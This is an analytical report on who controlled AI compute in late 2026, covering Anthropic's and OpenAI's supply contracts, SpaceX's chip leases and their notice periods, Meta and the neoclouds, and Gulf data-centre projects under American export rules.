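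*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) sets out the terms with the three main cloud suppliers. The figure for the TPU supplier Broadcom comes from a September draft of the prospectus described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

| Supplier | Anthropic owes | Period | How the deal can end or shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
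| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it; Anthropic also pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | if Microsoft breaches the contract, or block by block for capacity it has not delivered |
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | about $161.2 billion | not given | only if one side defaults |

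These terms bind Anthropic to pay, but they don't guarantee that the chips will arrive on time. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. The numbers also go out of date quickly. Microsoft's minimum was $31.4 billion in the September draft and had grown by more than 40% by November.

About $213.8 billion of the total is less certain, because suppliers still need to find money, buildings or permits, or because someone still has a right to cancel (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). For example, $34.9 billion of a deal with the neocloud Lambda lapses if Lambda can't secure the lease on its facility. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, while Anthropic warned in its November filing that suppliers who couldn't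 borrow might deliver late or not at all. Both can be right, because most of the exposed capacity is still well in the future, with only $4.3 billion of the conditional money due by September 2027.

Power figures need the same care, because the total in a deal can far exceed the capacity due to be running soon. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in April to spend over $100 billion on up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon over a decade. The target for the end of 2026 was about 1 gigawatt of running Trainium chips.

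Less is known about OpenAI's contracts. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and outside forecasters expected 5 to 6 by the end of 2026. OpenAI expects to share the costs of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme, with SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX. But only the Abilene campus was operating when Epoch AI wrote its documentation in September 2026, so a sprint starting now could not use the rest of Stargate.

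### Anthropic's compute in late 2026

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's third-quarter spending was 77% higher than in the second quarter, so a lab with enough money and willing suppliers can add a great deal of compute in three months.

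Anthropic pays heavily to add compute quickly. Cape Fear Advisors quote its explanation that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments and cost "significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity. Inferring the size of its fleet from the bill is therefore risky. Anthropic's first-quarter bill of about $3.3 billion, divided by its fleet at the end of 2025, works out at roughly $1.30 per H100e-hour. At that price, the third-quarter bill of $9.9 billion would have paid for 3.4 million H100e. But SpaceX charges Google about $4.50 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic's short-term suppliers charged the same, and the rest of its compute still cost $1.30, the $5.0 billion bought only 0.5 million H100e and the remaining $4.9 billion bought 1.7 million, a total of 2.2 million.

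The total would then be about 2.2 million H100e, averaged over the quarter. This is nearly twice the December 2025 fleet, while spending grew fourfold. The calculation is rough because the spending includes some infrastructure other than chips and the short-term price is a guess. Anthropic may also have less secure control of the expensive capacity, since either party can end its SpaceX leases on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

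Most of Anthropic's compute has gone to research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. If the same split applied to 2.2 million H100e, about 1.5 million would be used for research, and Anthropic could move half of those to a new method without affecting customers. The share used to serve customers may have risen since, because Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand is high.

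### Moving half of OpenAI's inference

OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so a sprint that needed more than its research chips would have to take some from customers. Using the December 2025 figures:

1.74 million × ½ for inference × ½ moved ≈ 435,000 H100e

Given the range for OpenAI's whole fleet, this figure could be anywhere from about 310,000 to 550,000 H100e. At 40% of peak speed, 435,000 H100e would perform about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. OpenAI already has the machines and the right to use them, so a month is a reasonable time to reassign them. Running one training job across all of them would be harder, because chips that serve customers may be spread over many sites.

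OpenAI's roughly one billion users would lose half of the capacity that serves them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand despite record spending, so there was little spare capacity to absorb a cut. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) describes a milder shortage that month, when heavy users reached their limits after a few prompts and planned their working days around quiet hours. With half the capacity gone, OpenAI would have to impose much tighter limits, serve smaller models or make people wait, especially at busy times of day.

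A month's cut would cost OpenAI almost $0.9 billion if revenue fell in line with capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), and Anthropic's part was about $9 billion. That leaves roughly $21 billion for OpenAI, or $1.75 billion a month. OpenAI could reduce the loss by cutting free users first, but it would save nothing on rent if its contracts, like Anthropic's largest ones, require it to pay for the chips however it uses them.

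Some of the lost customers might not come back. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. OpenAI's business customers could switch to a rival whose service hadn't slowed down. A billion dollars is a small price for a method that OpenAI is sure will work, so the risk of losing customers to Anthropic or Google is a better reason to hesitate. That risk grows the longer the cut lasts.

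By the end of 2026, the same decision would involve far more hardware. If OpenAI's fleet grows three- to fourfold during the year, as its spending plans and outside forecasts suggest, it will reach 5 to 7 million H100e, a quarter of which is 1.3 to 1.7 million. The revenue at risk has also grown, with the two companies' combined annual rate reaching $105 billion by August.

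## Owners that rent capacity out: SpaceX, Meta and the neoclouds

To sprint, OpenAI would have to take chips away from its customers. SpaceX had the opposite problem in early 2026, when it owned one of the world's largest AI data centres but couldn't use it well. It rented the whole site to Anthropic, a competitor, and then rented out newer chips too. Whether such an owner could still sprint depends on how fast it could get the chips back and whether it would want them.

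### What went wrong at Colossus 1

xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, got the first part of Colossus 1 running in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report on what happened when SpaceX tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The links were too slow, the network inside Colossus 1 was ageing, and the site held several generations of Nvidia chips.

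Those faults matter most for a single large training run. Each chip works through its share of the data and then exchanges results with the others before the next step can start, so the whole run goes at the pace of its slowest part. If engineers give equal shares to H100s and to chips 2.5 times as fast, the faster chips spend 60% of each computing step waiting. Engineers can hand the faster chips larger shares, but that takes careful balancing. Distance adds to the trouble. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries a trillion bits a second. (These figures are only illustrative, and there are ways to exchange results less often.)

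Inference suffers much less, because a small group of chips can answer a request without waiting for the rest of the building. Experiments that fit on one type of chip also suffer much less. Colossus 1 was therefore worth more to a tenant with many small jobs than to SpaceX, which wanted one huge cluster for its Grok models. SpaceX said in a prospectus filed in May 2026 that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, one of its newer sites, which use only Blackwell chips.

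Constantin writes that SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 because it couldn't make the site work, not because it had capacity to spare. SpaceX describes the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". Both can be true if the chips were unused because they were hard to use. In a sprint, Colossus 1 could work well for a method that needed a lot of inference, but a method that needed a single enormous training run would hit the same problems SpaceX did.

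Technical faults can't explain the later leases, though. By June Anthropic was also renting chips at Colossus 2, and SpaceX was soon leasing its newest hardware to other customers.

### The leases and their notice periods

The terms of the Anthropic lease changed twice in five months. Under the terms in SpaceX's May prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the later changes through both companies' filings. The final prospectus in June put the capacity at about 325,000 Nvidia chips and added that neither side could give notice in the first three months. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The payments come to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December.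 There are now two agreements, and neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other.

Google's lease covers about 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. The Next Web reported that Google called the lease bridge capacity to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise. According to Verdict, Google could cancel if SpaceX missed a 30 September delivery deadline by more than a month, or take fewer chips for a lower fee. From the start of 2027, either party can leave on 90 days' notice.

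The smallest of these leases is with Reflection AI, a two-year-old startup that develops open-source models. The price is $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for GB300s, some of Nvidia's latest chips (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). If Reflection pays as much per chip as Google does, it leases about 18,000 of them.

| Tenant | Full monthly fee | Notice possible from | Earliest SpaceX could have the chips back |
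|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first agreement | $3.1 billion for both | January 2027 | early April 2027 |
| Anthropic, second agreement | (included above) | March 2027 | end of May 2027 |
| Google | $920 million | January 2027 | about 1 April 2027 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | October 2026 | early March 2027, with notice in early December |

If someone found a new method today, SpaceX would wait three months to get back the smallest block of chips it rents out, and nearly six months for part of the largest. Judging by the May prospectus alone, one would have expected SpaceX to get back all the chips it rents to Anthropic within 90 days.

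SpaceX wanted the short notice period. Cape Fear Advisors quote Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, writing in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's." According to the prospectus, the structure lets SpaceX reallocate the capacity to its own projects if needed. SpaceX also had a legal reason to emphasize the right to leave. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, had asked whether SpaceX should publish the contracts, which it would have to do if its business depended substantially on them. SpaceX answered that either side could leave, and that it could easily find other customers "given the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity".

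By October it had accepted a longer lock-in for 2.5 times the monthly fee. It seems to have come to value the rent more than the option to take its chips back.

### Renting versus developing

Musk more or less confirmed this in November. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report based on three people familiar with the matter. Musk told staff that SpaceX was behind its competitors and that what each chip earns matters more than benchmark scores. He also said that companies that couldn't cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out.

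ITHome's summary of the same report adds that in August Musk briefly renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He made some of them explain every week why they needed their expensive chips. *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk called wasting GPUs a firing offence and sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

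SpaceX has difficulty earning as much from its own products as from that rent. Its Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users by early November, but Musk called the cost of serving them "unsustainably high" compared with revenue (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). SpaceX has also lost pretraining staff, and half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. With fewer people to run large training jobs, SpaceX has less use for a large cluster, and renting it out leaves the remaining staff with less compute.

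Rent is now a large part of SpaceX's revenue. A single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of the company's $14.6 billion in third-quarter revenue. The leases in the table will bring in about $4.2 billion a month at full delivery. That would be nearly 60% of revenue if other revenue stays at roughly its third-quarter level of $3 billion a month. Parekh credits the AI business with SpaceX's first profit as a public company, in October.

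### Would SpaceX take its chips back?

SpaceX's price to Google gives a rough idea of how much is at stake. At $4.50 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's full monthly fee would pay for:

$3.1 billion ÷ (730 hours × $4.50) ≈ 0.94 million H100e

The true number may be higher, because Anthropic paid much less per chip in its original deal, about $3,850 a month compared with Google's $8,400, although many of Anthropic's chips were older. Either way, Anthropic is renting close to a million H100e from SpaceX, more than SpaceX had running in total a year earlier.

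The tenant keeps the machines during a notice period. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, Anthropic could get almost 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP out of those chips. So if both companies learned of the method at the same time, Anthropic could finish a very large training run on SpaceX's hardware before SpaceX started one. Giving notice would also warn Anthropic that SpaceX had found something worth giving up billions of dollars a month in rent for.

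SpaceX could avoid waiting out the notice period by paying a tenant to leave early, or by breaking the contract and paying damages. A tenant that knew about the new method would probably refuse the money, and a court might order SpaceX to keep the machines available. Breaking a lease would also alarm its other customers. Even so, the notice period is a contractual limit that SpaceX could physically override, because it still runs the building.

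The decision would be Musk's. SpaceX's June 2026 *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* puts his share of the votes at 84.3% before the listing and about 83.6% after it. He could give up half the company's revenue without persuading other shareholders, which few chief executives could do.

SpaceX may be able to begin a serious sprint without recalling the chips it leases out. Musk claims, according to ITHome, that the company has added more than a million AI chips. If its tenants have between 500,000 and 700,000, depending on what Anthropic pays per chip, SpaceX would still have at least 300,000. If most of those are Blackwells, they amount to perhaps 750,000 H100e. This estimate depends on a round number from Musk. The $74 billion of data centres SpaceX plans in Arizona and Texas would come too late to help.

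SpaceX could also get the staff it lacks by buying other companies. In April it agreed to supply compute to Cursor, which makes AI coding software, and to work with Cursor on improving Grok. The deal included an option to buy Cursor at a $60 billion valuation, and SpaceX has since signed a merger agreement. Cursor brings engineers and a stream of data from programmers' daily work, though running a very large pretraining job takes different skills.

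### Meta's plan to sell excess compute

Meta has far more chips than SpaceX and has been slower to rent them out. On an earnings call in October 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that outside companies kept asking Meta for compute or for paid access to its models. Meta hadn't sold either then, but he said it could if it overbuilt. In 2026 Meta began planning to sell its excess compute.

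Until a customer signs, Meta's plan to sell capacity doesn't reduce what it could use in a sprint. Its leaders can still move the chips to a new method whenever they like, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes. If Meta rented out a tenth of the 2.3 million H100e it had bought by the end of 2025, those 230,000 would count as the customers' compute under three-year leases, but Meta could take them back in three months under SpaceX's terms.

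Meta's control over its compute also depends on what it sells. If it rents out whole clusters, the tenants decide what runs on them, and one of them might be the lab that found the new method. If it sells pay-per-use access to its own models, it keeps control of the hardware and could slow the service down in an emergency, much as OpenAI could. A regulator could not tell from an announcement of "cloud revenue" which of the two Meta was selling.

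Meta has also been renting capacity from others. In 2025 it signed contracts with CoreWeave for up to $14.2 billion and with Nebius for about $3 billion. Those contracts make it doubtful that Meta has much idle hardware suited to a large training run, though it could still have older or scattered chips to spare, as SpaceX did at Colossus 1.

### The neoclouds

SpaceX and Meta can use their chips themselves instead of renting them out. A neocloud's whole business is renting out chips, and a handful of large customers account for most of it.

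| Neocloud | Large customers | What is known about the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta | OpenAI's are worth up to $22.4 billion and Meta's up to $14.2 billion (2025) |
| Nebius | Microsoft, Meta | Microsoft's is worth at least $17.4 billion through 2031 (2025) |
| Nscale | Microsoft, Anthropic | Microsoft ordered about 200,000 GB300 chips (2025) |
| Lambda | Microsoft, Anthropic | $34.9 billion of Anthropic's depends on a building lease |
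| Crusoe | Oracle and OpenAI, at Abilene | the site had about 510,000 H100e in March 2026 |

Many of these contracts are for capacity that neoclouds have not yet built. Parekh puts the commitments to Nscale and Lambda in Anthropic's draft prospectus at up to $86 billion. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find the financing.

CoreWeave has the best-documented running fleet, about 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Before its stock-market listing in March 2025, it told investors that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts, under which customers pay whether or not they use the chips. Microsoft provided 62% of that year's revenue. If 96% of the end-2025 fleet was also committed, only about 31,000 H100e were free. Revenue is an imperfect guide to capacity, but the free share would have to be many times larger for CoreWeave itself to have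 enough for a sprint.

A neocloud has other reasons not to try. Most neoclouds lack the team they would need to train a frontier model. (Nebius has an AI research group, but it is small compared with a frontier lab.) A neocloud would also be unlikely to hear of the new method early, since labs don't explain their research to the companies that rent them chips. And neoclouds often borrow against their customers' contracts, so breaking one to free the chips could put the company in default on its loans.

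A neocloud can choose who gets capacity that becomes available. CoreWeave's contracts lasted about four years on average when it went public. If their end dates were spread evenly, about one forty-eighth of the fleet, or 16,000 H100e, would come up for renewal each month. The real figure is probably much lower, because CoreWeave has grown so fast that most of its contracts are recent.

New buildings matter more. Neoclouds have usually sold these in advance too, but when buildings for two customers are both late, the neocloud has some say over which it finishes first. During a sprint, an extra 50,000 chips in the first month could be worth more to a lab than 100,000 in the third. A neocloud could favour the lab that pays most, or an existing customer it can't risk upsetting, such as Microsoft. Smaller developers would have the most to lose, since they can't outbid the labs and have no fleet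 of their own to fall back on.

### How little was unclaimed in 2026

Prices suggest that for most of 2026 an outsider could not have rented a large cluster at short notice. H100 rental prices had risen 40% by spring, and Nebius was still able to raise its prices by about a fifth in October. In November 2025, Nebius said that a lack of capacity had limited the size of its deal with Meta.

The behaviour of the biggest buyers is better evidence than the price lists. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and still agreed to pay SpaceX $11 billion a year for chips. Anthropic took $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, even though the expense pushed it into an operating loss. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that compute cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents the quarter before. They also point out that SpaceX's largest customer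 paid it almost exactly $5.0 billion in the same three months. They do not conclude that the two sums are the same money, but that seems likely because Bloomberg reported that the customer is Anthropic.

If so, a single deal made up a large part of the short-term market in 2026. Before May, SpaceX had chips that it could have used in a sprint, rented to a startup or left idle. By December, a frontier lab was renting most of the capacity that SpaceX was willing to rent out.

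### How spare capacity could come back

Rents had already started to fall by the beginning of December, and Anthropic was reportedly handing some chips back to SpaceX. If demand keeps weakening, who ends up with the surplus depends on the contracts. Anthropic must pay its three main cloud suppliers even for capacity it doesn't use, Sean reports, while its own customers can leave at short notice. Kahn sees this as a threat to Anthropic's margins, but it would help in a sprint, because Anthropic would have idle chips it was already paying for. If it had 2.2 million H100e and used a third of them for customers, a fall of a quarter in customers' use would free about 180,000.

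Capacity rented on short-notice terms would instead go back to its owner. Cape Fear Advisors expect SpaceX to be the first supplier that Anthropic drops, because its chips are expensive and Anthropic intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. Forlini reports that Anthropic also plans to have its own data centres. SpaceX could therefore get back close to a million H100e of capacity during 2027 without asking for it, when other owners would also be looking for tenants. SpaceX, which has struggled to use the compute it has, would then hold the largest block of uncommitted AI compute that anyone has had since the shortage began.

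However, Anthropic may not have replacement capacity by spring 2027, when it can first leave SpaceX. It expects to make nearly all of the payments under its conditional contracts after September 2027. Until those suppliers deliver, it has good reason to keep paying SpaceX.

Failures among the neoclouds could also release chips. In October Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centres, and that the "200+ neoclouds" faced "guppy-level death and consolidation". He is not a neutral judge, because he competes with them in renting out chips. When a neocloud fails, its tenants may well stay, since whoever takes over the machines will want the rent. The chips most likely to change hands are those that a failed company had ordered or stored but never installed, which can't be used in a sprint.

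### What to ask about a lease

Whether an owner can take back rented compute depends on who can end the contract. SpaceX's leases let either side leave. Amazon's contract with Anthropic ends early only if Amazon commits a serious breach, so Amazon owns those chips but has no right to recall them for its own models. These terms can change without any public announcement from the owner. Cape Fear Advisors found no SpaceX filing after June that names Anthropic, and the longer lock-in became public only because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. A regulator that wants to know who controls a cluster should therefore ask both the owner and the tenant for the original contract and any amendments.

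The next step is to work out how fast the chips could move, counting from today rather than from the start of the notice period. On 5 December 2026, "90 days' notice" meant a wait of 90 days for Reflection's chips and nearly six months for some of Anthropic's. Chips count as the tenant's in any sprint shorter than their wait, and are contested in a longer one.

The final question is who would get the chips next. An owner with a research team might keep them, though SpaceX told the regulator that it could just as easily find another customer. A neocloud would almost certainly rent them out again, perhaps to a lab already waiting for capacity. The type of chip also matters. If SpaceX took back Colossus 1, it would get the same mixed hardware and slow links that made it look for a tenant.

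## State-backed projects in the Gulf

If SpaceX broke a lease, the tenant could sue in an American court. OpenAI would have less protection in Abu Dhabi, where it plans to use AI chips in a data centre that G42, an Emirati AI company, is building. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the president's brother. Saudi Arabia also has a state-backed AI company, Humain. If a new training method suddenly made AI chips far more valuable, either government might be tempted to seize machines that foreign tenants were using. At the end of 2026, though, there were still very few such machines in either country.

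### From announcement to running chips

Nvidia needs an American licence to export chips to the Gulf, so it can deliver a project's chips only after the licence is granted. Reports often mix up announcements, licences and deliveries. Only the chips in the last row of the table could be used in a sprint.

| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5-gigawatt campus, including the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE | 600,000 Nvidia chips; a 500-megawatt site with xAI |
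| Licensed for export | 35,000 GB300 chips for G42; since July 2026, approved recipients need no licence | 35,000 GB300 chips for Humain |
| Delivered | a first batch by May 2026, size unknown | a first shipment in December 2025, size unknown |
| Running in December 2026 | Stargate UAE not yet; about 2,000 chips at the Emirati company Aleria | unknown, probably small |

### Stargate UAE

The American and Emirati governments unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States, with G42 leading a group of American partners. The first gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster. EnterpriseAM reported that G42 is building the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

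The partners promised the first 200 megawatts for 2026. By December, G42's data-centre company Khazna had finished the two buildings and was starting to commission them, which involves testing the power, cooling and networks before customers move in, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. A sprint starting now couldn't use the site, but one starting in the spring might. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

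The research firm TrendForce estimated how many chips 200 megawatts could support, in a calculation that GDN Online reported. A server with 72 GB300s, a recent Blackwell chip, draws about 140 kilowatts, so the site could run about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. A GB300 is about as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as the GB200, or roughly 2.5 H100e:

100,000 chips × 2.5 H100e ≈ 250,000 H100e

At this ratio, the full gigawatt would hold about 1.25 million H100e, roughly what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. All five gigawatts would hold slightly more than the five frontier labs combined had then. Newer chips will raise these figures, but they will be lower if the 200 megawatts also have to power cooling.

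Few of those chips had arrived by the spring. In May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced that the first batch had arrived and more were coming, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). G42's original licence covered only 35,000 GB300s, enough to fill about a third of the first 200 megawatts.

OpenAI is the best-known tenant, but the partners haven't made public how they will divide the machines. If G42 kept even a fifth of the first phase, it could put 50,000 H100e on a new method without taking anything from a tenant. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the full gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. That suggests a lot of inference for local users, much of it on OpenAI's models. G42 also names Microsoft, AMD, Qualcomm and Cerebras as partners in AAP's *G42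 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, but AMD and Qualcomm sell chips, so a partner is not necessarily a tenant.

### How the war changed the plan

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

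Four of Reuters' sources said officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus over several sites. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned, and the first phase should stay where it is, with some extra protection.

Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy, but also harder to use for a single large training run, as SpaceX found when it tried to link its campuses. The mountains that Emirati officials have in mind are in the north and northeast of the country, far from Abu Dhabi.

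### Emirati chips in America

Emirati companies also hold compute in the United States, which is easy to count in the wrong country. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) is about a company that serves Emirati government bodies, but all 16,000 chips are for an American data centre. Aleria is starting there with 8,640 Blackwells, about 22,000 H100e. In the UAE, it has 28 racks of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, with 72 chips each, which it says are already running. Even if each of those 2,016 chips were worth ten H100e, they would add only about 20,000 H100e.

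G42's subsidiary Core42 has taken 20 megawatts in a converted Minneapolis office building, according to Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026). If Core42 used all of that power for GB300s, it would have about 25,000 H100e. With Aleria's full 16,000 chips, the two companies would have about 65,000 H100e in the United States. They could use these chips in a sprint, but American authorities, not the Emirati government, could seize them by force.

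The largest Emirati purchase contributes even less to a sprint. A consortium that includes the state-backed investor MGX bought the American data-centre operator Aligned at an enterprise value of $40 billion (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*), but owning an operator doesn't give MGX the right to use its tenants' chips.

### Saudi Arabia's 600,000 chips

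Humain said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, which would equal 1.5 million H100e if they were all Blackwells. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain's October 2026 expansion programme covers about 27,000 chips, 4.5% of the planned 600,000, and up to 84 megawatts. Humain plans to start installing Blackwells in the last quarter of 2026 and Vera Rubin systems in 2027, according to *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most of the programme would therefore come too late for a sprint that began today.

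The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will get 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts. If each megawatt powers the same number of chips, about 11,000 chips would be left for Humain and its other customers. If those chips are Blackwells, they would amount to about 27,000 H100 equivalents, around 2% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

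Humain already had some chips before this programme. Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reports that its chief executive announced a first shipment in December 2025 and promised to install it rapidly. He didn't say how many chips it contained, so Humain's running capacity is uncertain. A single shipment under a 35,000-chip licence can't have been very large by frontier-lab standards.

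The 500-megawatt site with xAI is much further off. Elon Musk announced it in November 2025, and a year later Hancock still described it as a future project. There is no sign of running capacity there. The 50 megawatts for an American customer could conceivably be the first part of it, but that is a guess. SpaceX also has less reason to hurry than before, because it has rented out so many of its American chips.

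Humain is financing far more grid capacity than its chips will use. In November 2026 it signed two loans with a state infrastructure fund, one of up to $293 million for chips that need about 25 megawatts, and one of up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. The bet may turn out to be good, but grid connections provide no compute without chips, so counting the full gigawatt would overstate the compute capacity Humain is financing by a factor of about 40.

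Nebius, another foreign company, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 of the first 100 megawatts at Humain's next site, at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

### What the November 2025 licences allow

The American government can restrict exports of Nvidia's chips even to friendly states. In November 2025 it approved the sale of "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s each to G42 and Humain (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). The statement's wording could also mean a joint limit, but *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) confirms that the limit applies to each company separately.

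35,000 chips × 2.5 H100e ≈ 88,000 H100e per company

This is about 7% of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and 4% of the 2.2 million H100e it may have had by the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that contains two such chips, so the percentages double if the department was counting modules. Humain's October programme would use up more than three-quarters of its licence, unless Humain or its American customer has another licence. Vera Rubin chips would use up the licence faster, because the limit is in GB300 equivalents.

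The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not spell out. In the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), Mohammed Soliman urged the department to publish them so that everyone would know the standards for guarding buildings, protecting networks and keeping technology away from restricted countries. G42 says only that a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment will govern its chips.

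### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau went much further for the UAE in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. It allows the same for G42, Core42 and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic isn't on the list, so it would have to apply for approval before receiving its own chips in the UAE.

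The rule does not limit the number of chips, but the wider partnership permits up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. At 2.5 H100e each, one year's allowance would equal Anthropic's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

In exchange for looser US export controls, the UAE has promised to match its domestic AI construction with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It has also agreed to cut its AI ties with China. The US did not loosen controls for Saudi Arabia, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), and members of Congress want to tighten controls on chip exports again.

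*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list, and that separate controls on particular uses still apply. The rule also covers transfers inside the country, so G42 couldn't simply pass its chips to Emirati state-owned corporations, none of which is on the list. Even MGX needs licences, although the bureau intends to look favourably on its applications.

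This part of the rule would not stop the government from moving a tenant's chips to the defence ministry, because the ministry is an approved recipient. The tenant's contract would stop it, and the conditions of the licence under which the chips arrived might too.

The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they have become American companies or won a new approval. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by TNW. If the exemption lapsed, the two firms couldn't get new chips, but they would probably keep the ones already running.

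An American undersecretary of state told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its Emirati clusters in breach of export rules. Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, has a seat on G42's board and the right to audit its use of American technology. These arrangements could expose a Chinese company secretly renting chips, and they would quickly reveal a seizure, but they couldn't physically prevent one.

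### American outposts or Gulf assets?

Soliman sees the Gulf campuses as an extension of American computing power. American labs and cloud companies would use them to serve Asia and Africa, and the host countries would depend on American technology as they grew. On this view, an analyst should count Stargate UAE mainly under OpenAI, much like a leased site in Texas.

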